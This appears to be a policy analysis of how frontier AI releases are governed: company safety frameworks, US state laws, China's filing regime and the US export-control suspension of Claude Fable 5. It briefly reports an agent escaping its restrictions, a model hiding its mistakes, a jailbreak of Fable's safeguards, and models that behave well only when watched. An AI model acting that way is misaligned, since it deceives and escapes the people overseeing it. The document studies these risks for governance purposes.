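- Customers would have disliked the same faults that worried the safety team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users.
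- OpenAI had just paused other training after an agent escaped its restrictions, and a second embarrassment would have been expensive.

A harder test would be a model that customers like and that endangers only other people. A chatbot that hides its mistakes annoys the person paying for it, but one that gives excellent help with a cyberattack may have no dissatisfied users. The company would then have to turn down revenue to protect strangers, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case provides little evidence about whether it would.

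### Did the companies fix their criteria before they knew the results?

In standard risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation then compares the results with these "pre-established criteria". A company that sets the criteria afterwards can always choose ones that its model meets.

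Developers are sometimes right to change a criterion after seeing a result, though. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its existing tests did not cover. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The model would have passed the original tests. Whether a change makes the criteria stricter or looser therefore matters as much as when it is made.

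| Date | Change | What the company already knew | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six | It had finished its latest evaluations three days late | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that its ASL-3 security standard must stop | It released Claude Opus 4 that month under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them | Looser |
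| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an AI research threshold | Looser |
| July 2026 | OpenAI added tests for long-running models | Its old tests had missed failures | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | It could not rule out critical cyber capabilities | Tighter |

None of these pairings proves that the result caused the change. Anthropic said that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations, and that its 2024 lapses posed minimal risk. Better tests could justify doubling the interval, though a three-day delay does not seem to.

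The February change has a more awkward history. Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Two weeks later, just as the rules were about to become demanding, it replaced the whole policy. Its stated reasons concern competition, and it would be unfair to assume that it was hiding another one.

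Google DeepMind decides in advance when a safety case is required, but sets the standard for passing it later. Its framework allows it to choose the specific safeguards once a model reaches a capability level, because it cannot always predict what future models will need. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may be nearing a critical level, but if a model crosses one and the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may raise the threshold. This is sensible when the original test was too easy, but it lets the company reinterpret a warning after receiving it.

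For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had published the capability threshold well in advance, but it was still working out what safeguards a Critical model needed. On 18 August it announced that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, and about two weeks later it began releasing Astra. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had announced in August, before the result, that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. However, the pass mark may simply have been the previous model's performance, which would block a worse model but allow an equally unsafe one.

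*A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all walked back or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented them from doing so. The claim fits Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's 2025 revision well. The evidence against Google DeepMind is weaker, because the latest version of its framework added lower capability levels, though it also made it less clear who approves a release.

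OpenAI has since proposed setting some criteria jointly. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later the company backed shared limits, citing the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as one reason. If competitors had to meet the same criterion, Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge would be much weaker.

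The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits, so a company that missed a shared criterion could still release its model, although its competitors would have clearer grounds to object.

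## What do American state laws require before release?

Three American states have turned parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. These laws do not require an official to approve a model, and releasing a dangerous model does not by itself break them. Legislators in California and New York voted for bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. California's governor vetoed the ban in 2024, and New York repealed its own in March 2026, about three months after its governor signed it.

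### The ban that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer could not release such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

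The ban also applied to a company's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A developer therefore could not have used a dangerous model on its own products while withholding it from the public.

The bill gave the developer other duties at each stage:

- before training, write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and build the means to shut it down completely
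- before use or release, assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards
- within 30 days after release, send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior
- every year from 2026, hire an independent auditor

The statement of compliance came closest to a safety case. The company had to assess the harms its model could cause and the risk that they would occur even if it followed its protocol. But the company could send the statement to the Attorney General a month after release, and the Attorney General did not have to accept it.

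Much of the bill relied on a duty of reasonable care, a concept from negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met the duty, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers could have raised or lowered the standard, since a weak protocol would look acceptable if all the others were weak too.

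The release ban was worded more strictly than the duty of care, because a careful developer could still violate the ban if the remaining risk was unreasonable. However, the bill did not define "unreasonable", and a court would probably have looked at much the same evidence for both.

SB 1047 would have put the burden of proof on the Attorney General, who would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable. Inconclusive evidence would therefore still have favoured release. But the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction, a court order to stop, before anyone was hurt. Fines would have applied only if a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that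 used $200 million of computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions".
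- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not specifically object to the release ban. His complaint that the bill covered basic functions is weak for general-purpose models, because someone can ask the model that drafts their emails for help with a weapon. His complaint that it targeted only large models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and still excludes small, specialised models. It leaves out the release ban, the duty of reasonable care, the audit and the shutdown requirement.

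### What the current laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and how it reviews the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects.

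The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Unlike the Model Report required of signatories to the EU Code, it does not have to argue that the risk is acceptable. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

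The RAISE Act and SB 315 copy most of this. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. So do most parts of SB 315, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Federal bills could override all three acts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must the developer write by release? | Protocol, risk assessment and test records | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report and a statement of ownership and contacts | Transparency report; framework from 2028 |
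| Must anyone approve it? | No | No | No | No |
| Is releasing an unsafe model itself unlawful? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York does make release conditional on one filing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. But the statement covers only the company's owners and contacts, so officials could not tell from it whether a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

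The New York office that receives these statements, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules requiring further reports, and could require developers to submit their frameworks. The act does not give it the power to reject a framework.

### How New York's ban disappeared

The RAISE Act no longer contains its original ban. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the act in June 2025 and the governor signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes that legislators would make in a second bill. The governor signed that bill on 27 March 2026, replacing the whole article with a new one.

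The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with its replacement text, a New York State Assembly bill (2026).

| Subject | Original act | Amended act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a dangerous model | A large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban. The framework must cover "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" |
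| Safeguards | "Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Describe "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the developer's own use of the model | Only making the model available to others |
| False statements | Unlawful if false or materially misleading, but only if made "knowingly" | Unlawful if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
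| Enforcement | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, with no mention of court orders |

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The ban may therefore have been in effect for about a week before the governor signed its repeal, although the replacement article applies only from 2027.

The amendment strengthened the act in some respects. It explicitly requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and it lowered the casualty threshold for the harms it covers from 100 to more than 50. Under the original act, a developer was responsible for a person's misuse of a model only if the misuse was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the amendment dropped that test. These changes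 broaden the risks a developer has to write about, but it can still release a model however large those risks are.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defended the original version because it "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". It would have done so, but only after release. No official could confirm beforehand that a release was lawful, so a developer would have had to guess whether a court would later find the risk unreasonable. Offshore operators must meet a similarly vague standard, but they find out whether the regulator is satisfied before they start work.

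### Where liability begins and ends

A disclosure law can still constrain a release, because a developer can be fined for departing from the framework it publishes. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented cyber-capable model from the EU example, has more than $500 million in revenue and releases the model in California on 6 October 2026. The developer's framework defines tier C2 as a 20% success rate at breaking into the simulated power company's network, but treats a model as C2 from 10% and requires stronger safeguards before its release. This time, the outside evaluators measure a 12% success rate, so the framework treats Heron as C2.

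| What the developer does | Likely liability under SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Adds the C2 safeguards, reports the 12% and releases Heron. Criminals get around the safeguards and cause a disaster | None for the release, though it must report the disaster to the state |
| Reports the 12% but releases Heron without the safeguards | Up to $1 million for not complying with its framework |
| Releases Heron without the safeguards and reports the result as 9% | A further penalty of up to $1 million for the false statement |
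| Raises C2 to 30% on 1 October, which moves the 10% limit to 15%, and releases Heron without the safeguards | Probably none, if it publishes the change and a justification by 31 October |

In the last case, Heron is equally dangerous and the public equally exposed, but the developer has followed the framework in force on the day of release. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change, so it can publish the weaker limit after people have started using the model. The developer must give a justification for the change, but SB 53 does not require the justification to be good.

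The Attorney General could still argue that the developer's announcement was misleading if it said on 6 October that Heron met the published framework while the developer's website still showed the old limit. The developer's justification for changing the limit could also be a false statement if it claimed that new research had prompted the change when its emails showed that it only wanted Heron to pass.

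The framework's own amendment rules could also prohibit it. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it. If this framework allowed changes to a tier only after outside experts had reviewed them, changing C2 without a review would breach it. A strict amendment rule would make the rest of the framework much harder to evade, but the developer decides whether to write one.

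Under SB 1047, raising the limit would have helped the developer much less. The Attorney General could have argued that releasing Heron without the safeguards was an unreasonable risk even if the framework allowed it, and a court could have compared the weakened protocol with rivals' protocols.

SB 53 may also discourage precise promises, because a promise to "consider additional measures" at C2 is much harder to break than a promise to withhold any C2 model. The law also doesn't require the legal framework to be the same document as the company's voluntary policy, so a company could make its firmer promises only in the voluntary policy. The Attorney General could then enforce those promises only through the ban on misleading statements.

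The penalties are small for companies of this size, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but not for an order to withdraw a model, so the developer might be able to pay the fine for releasing Heron without safeguards and keep selling it. The Attorney General would need to use another law to stop the sales, and SB 53 leaves other laws in force.

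Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York's act, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Someone hurt in a cyberattack could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the developer's departure from its own framework would be useful evidence. If the developer had weakened its framework first, the claimant would instead have to persuade a court that the new limit was careless.

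### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or, if later, 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. They are annual, so a developer can release a model in February and not have that release audited until December.

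The auditor mainly checks whether the company kept to its own plan. For Heron, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the test it had promised, applied its 10% limit and added the C2 safeguards. The audit would not cover whether 20% was a sensible threshold for C2. If the developer had raised that threshold to 30% and published the change on time, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the requirement "relatively modest" because the auditor does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

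The audit covers slightly more than compliance with the framework, though. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with the whole section that contains the framework duty, and that section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that the developer had described Heron's risk as low, despite its own evidence to the contrary, should therefore report it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. British nuclear inspectors similarly examine the organisation as well as the plant.

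SB 1047 used almost the same words as SB 315, "compliance with the requirements of this section", but its audit would have been much more demanding. That section included the release ban, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. SB 315's audit is narrower because SB 315 does not require developers to release only safe models.

The Illinois act partly protects the auditor's independence. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. But the company chooses the auditor, and the section on audits does not stop it from replacing one who was critical. The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of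 receiving it. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full text on request.

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, which is a fair answer on auditors and methods but a weaker one on standards. Without an industry standard, an auditor can still check a precise framework but can't do much with a vague one. The centre gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input".

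The centre also reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement and later removed it, but the act the legislature passed in June 2025 contains no such requirement. A later State Senate bill would add a "third party verifier", hired by the developer, to check the developer's compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills concerning the people who check AI systems. An early draft of SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification was voluntary in that draft, so a developer could have released a model without it but would have given up the legal protection. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Both bills spent a long time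 in the legislature, so these drafts are only a rough guide to the final laws.

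## Have governments vetted or stopped models without asking for a safety case?

China has vetted generative AI services, and the United States has stopped two models, without asking for an argument that the models were safe enough. China uses a test with numerical pass marks. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them, and officials never published what Anthropic had to do to satisfy them.

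### China's pass marks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models a company only uses internally. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the state. In practice, it files through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching the service.

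The numbers come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely keeps the same method. Neither is a law, but the CAC expects the assessment report in each filing to follow them.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
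| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword and classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The service's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

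The test in the last row keeps a provider from passing by refusing everything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious provider might otherwise block.

The provider writes the question banks and either hires an outside body to run the tests or runs them itself, in which case at least three responsible people must sign the report. The CAC then does its own testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials put batches of questions to a model, many of them politically sensitive, and that one company failed its first attempt without learning clearly why. It asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months. A provider can therefore meet every published numerical requirement and still fail, but it can revise its model and try again. By the end of 2024, 302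 services had completed the process.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (such as inciting people to overthrow the state), discrimination, commercial offences, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical advice. The question bank should have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

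The document covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control only in a general instruction, with no questions or pass mark attached. Under this instruction, providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

If a provider did include 40 questions about biological weapons in its sample of 1,000, its model could give expert help with all of them and still pass with 96%, provided every other answer was acceptable. The pass mark is 90%, and a recipe for a pathogen counts the same as an insult. The test also scores only a service's answers with its safeguards on, so a pass could not support an inability argument like the one in the biological sketch.

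Some researchers in China want more than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report does not represent Chinese policy. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as deployment control.

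### How the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's teams, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of tasks.

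At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

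Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

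Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or user.

The legal basis was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. Fable's users also receive only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers (distillation). But export rules do not treat giving a foreign national a program's compiled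 code as an export of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source from the compiled code.

Rozenshtein thinks the authority is at least plausible, particularly for the weights themselves. However, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law covered it. One company affected by the order challenged it in court on 23 June.

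The letter also came only ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing them. But the section doesn't forbid licensing under other laws, and Commerce relied on export law. A developer that read the order on 9 June would have had little reason to expect a licence requirement on 12 June.

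### What ended the suspension?

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what was dangerous about the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon operable.

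Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable produced code exploiting a flaw in one case, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including several older and weaker ones. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes him as referring to an evaluation of the "diversion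 risks now presented" by the models.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic had also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not explain this phrase.

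Commerce did not publish a criterion for imposing or lifting the suspension. "Diversion" is an export-control term for goods reaching the wrong user, and it does not define how strong a developer's safeguards must be. It is also unclear how much the new evidence mattered. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had found inadequate. The changes before the suspension ended were a fix for one technique and Anthropic's promises.

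Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, so he regarded it as an approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said that CAISI did that kind of assessment, and that other departments had not reviewed the letter because no such review was required.

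Turan (2026) reports that two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. But the company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to everyone. Reddie also considers a jailbreak-proof model unattainable for now.

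Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high for ease because it took little more than an ordinary request. The published proposal has no method for combining the scores and no threshold for a suspension, so it would not have settled the dispute in June.

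### Arrangements that depend on consent

The executive order creates a classified benchmark, which the Director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners, and to let officials help select those partners. The benchmark does not set a score that a model must stay below before release.

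On 4 August, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework's terms. Without them, a smaller developer that was not at the meeting could not easily prepare for a review.

The word "voluntary" can also be misleading, because a developer may legally refuse a government request but since June has had a good reason not to. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied and delayed the full public launch, although it objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if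 they don't follow the path in the executive order.

CAISI and AISI both test models before release under agreements with developers, but neither can block a release. Britain has no frontier AI statute, so AISI has no legal power to demand a safety case or even access to a model. AISI tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it had no authority over Anthropic's decision to release the model or over the American order that led Anthropic to cut off British users.

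South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers do not have to wait for the ministry to accept the results. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

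On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves.

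The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in the Illinois audits, the auditor checks the company against its own plan and does not judge whether the model is safe enough to release. The accord does mention that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

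| Arrangement | What the developer has to satisfy | Can officials refuse a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's filing regime | Published pass marks and the CAC's own tests | Yes |
| US export-control letter | No published standard | Yes, by requiring a licence, though the legal basis is disputed |
| US executive order | A secret threshold that decides only which models are covered | No |
| Testing by CAISI and AISI | No pass mark | No |
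| White House accord | The company's own controls | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Not in advance, but the ministry can order a violation to stop |

### A test that misses the danger and an order without a standard

Heron, the invented model, broke into a simulated power company's network in 9% of attempts. Under the Chinese standard, it would face questions about subjects such as politics, discrimination and trade secrets, and would pass if 950 of its 1,000 answers were acceptable and it met the other marks. Its score would not reflect its hacking ability, so the standard would give the developer no reason to reduce that ability.

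In the United States, Commerce could suspend Heron after a researcher reported one jailbreak. The developer could block that technique, but it would not know whether the next jailbreak would bring another letter, or whether a 5% success rate would have prevented the first letter. The sensible response would be to stay on good terms with officials. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient.

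One advantage of discretion is that officials can respond to a danger that nobody had written a question about. Amazon's report reached the government within three days of the launch, and a fixed set of questions might never have covered the technique it described. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is equally flexible, but it comes from a published statute, and the company can challenge its use in court under the statute's terms.

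A safety case would have required both sides in the Fable dispute to be more precise. If Anthropic had claimed that nobody could get around Fable's safeguards, Amazon's report would have disproved the claim, but almost any jailbreak would disprove such a claim about any model. If Anthropic had instead claimed that Fable, with its safeguards, gave attackers no significant help beyond what other available models already gave them, Amazon's report would have mattered only if those models could not do the same things. Anthropic and CAISI could have tested in advance whether they could, and Commerce would have had to say which claim it thought was false.

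## What would the proposed laws require developers to prove?

Most researchers who propose laws for frontier AI want the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. The main bill in Congress would instead require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, and a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would require the government to prove this to a judge. These rules lead to much the same decision unless evaluators cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, as has already happened to Anthropic and OpenAI with their own models.

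### Proposals that make the developer prove safety

*Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator list the risks that matter and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its work keeps every risk below the limit. The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

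These limits are only illustrations, and they lack a unit, such as "per model per year". If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model in each year, 20 models on the market for ten years could together have a 0.2% chance of causing a biological catastrophe (20 × 10 ÷ 100,000) without breaking the rule. A single limit for the whole industry would be far stricter, so a law would have to state which kind applies.

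The developer can draw on several kinds of evidence:

- how the model behaves in tests, including attempts to make it misbehave
- what happens inside the model, as far as anyone can interpret it
- how the developer built the model, ideally with mathematical guarantees
- how the company works, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans

Behavioural tests alone would rarely be enough. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them. *Affirmative safety* therefore suggests testing the developer's tools for detecting deception. In this test, someone trains a set of models, some of which follow instructions only when they infer that a person is watching. All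 the models give identical answers on the inputs chosen for the test, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings.

According to the paper itself, by 2024 research on individual neural activations had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such an argument. A regulator that strictly enforced 1 in 100,000 would probably have had to refuse any model capable enough to need more than an inability argument.

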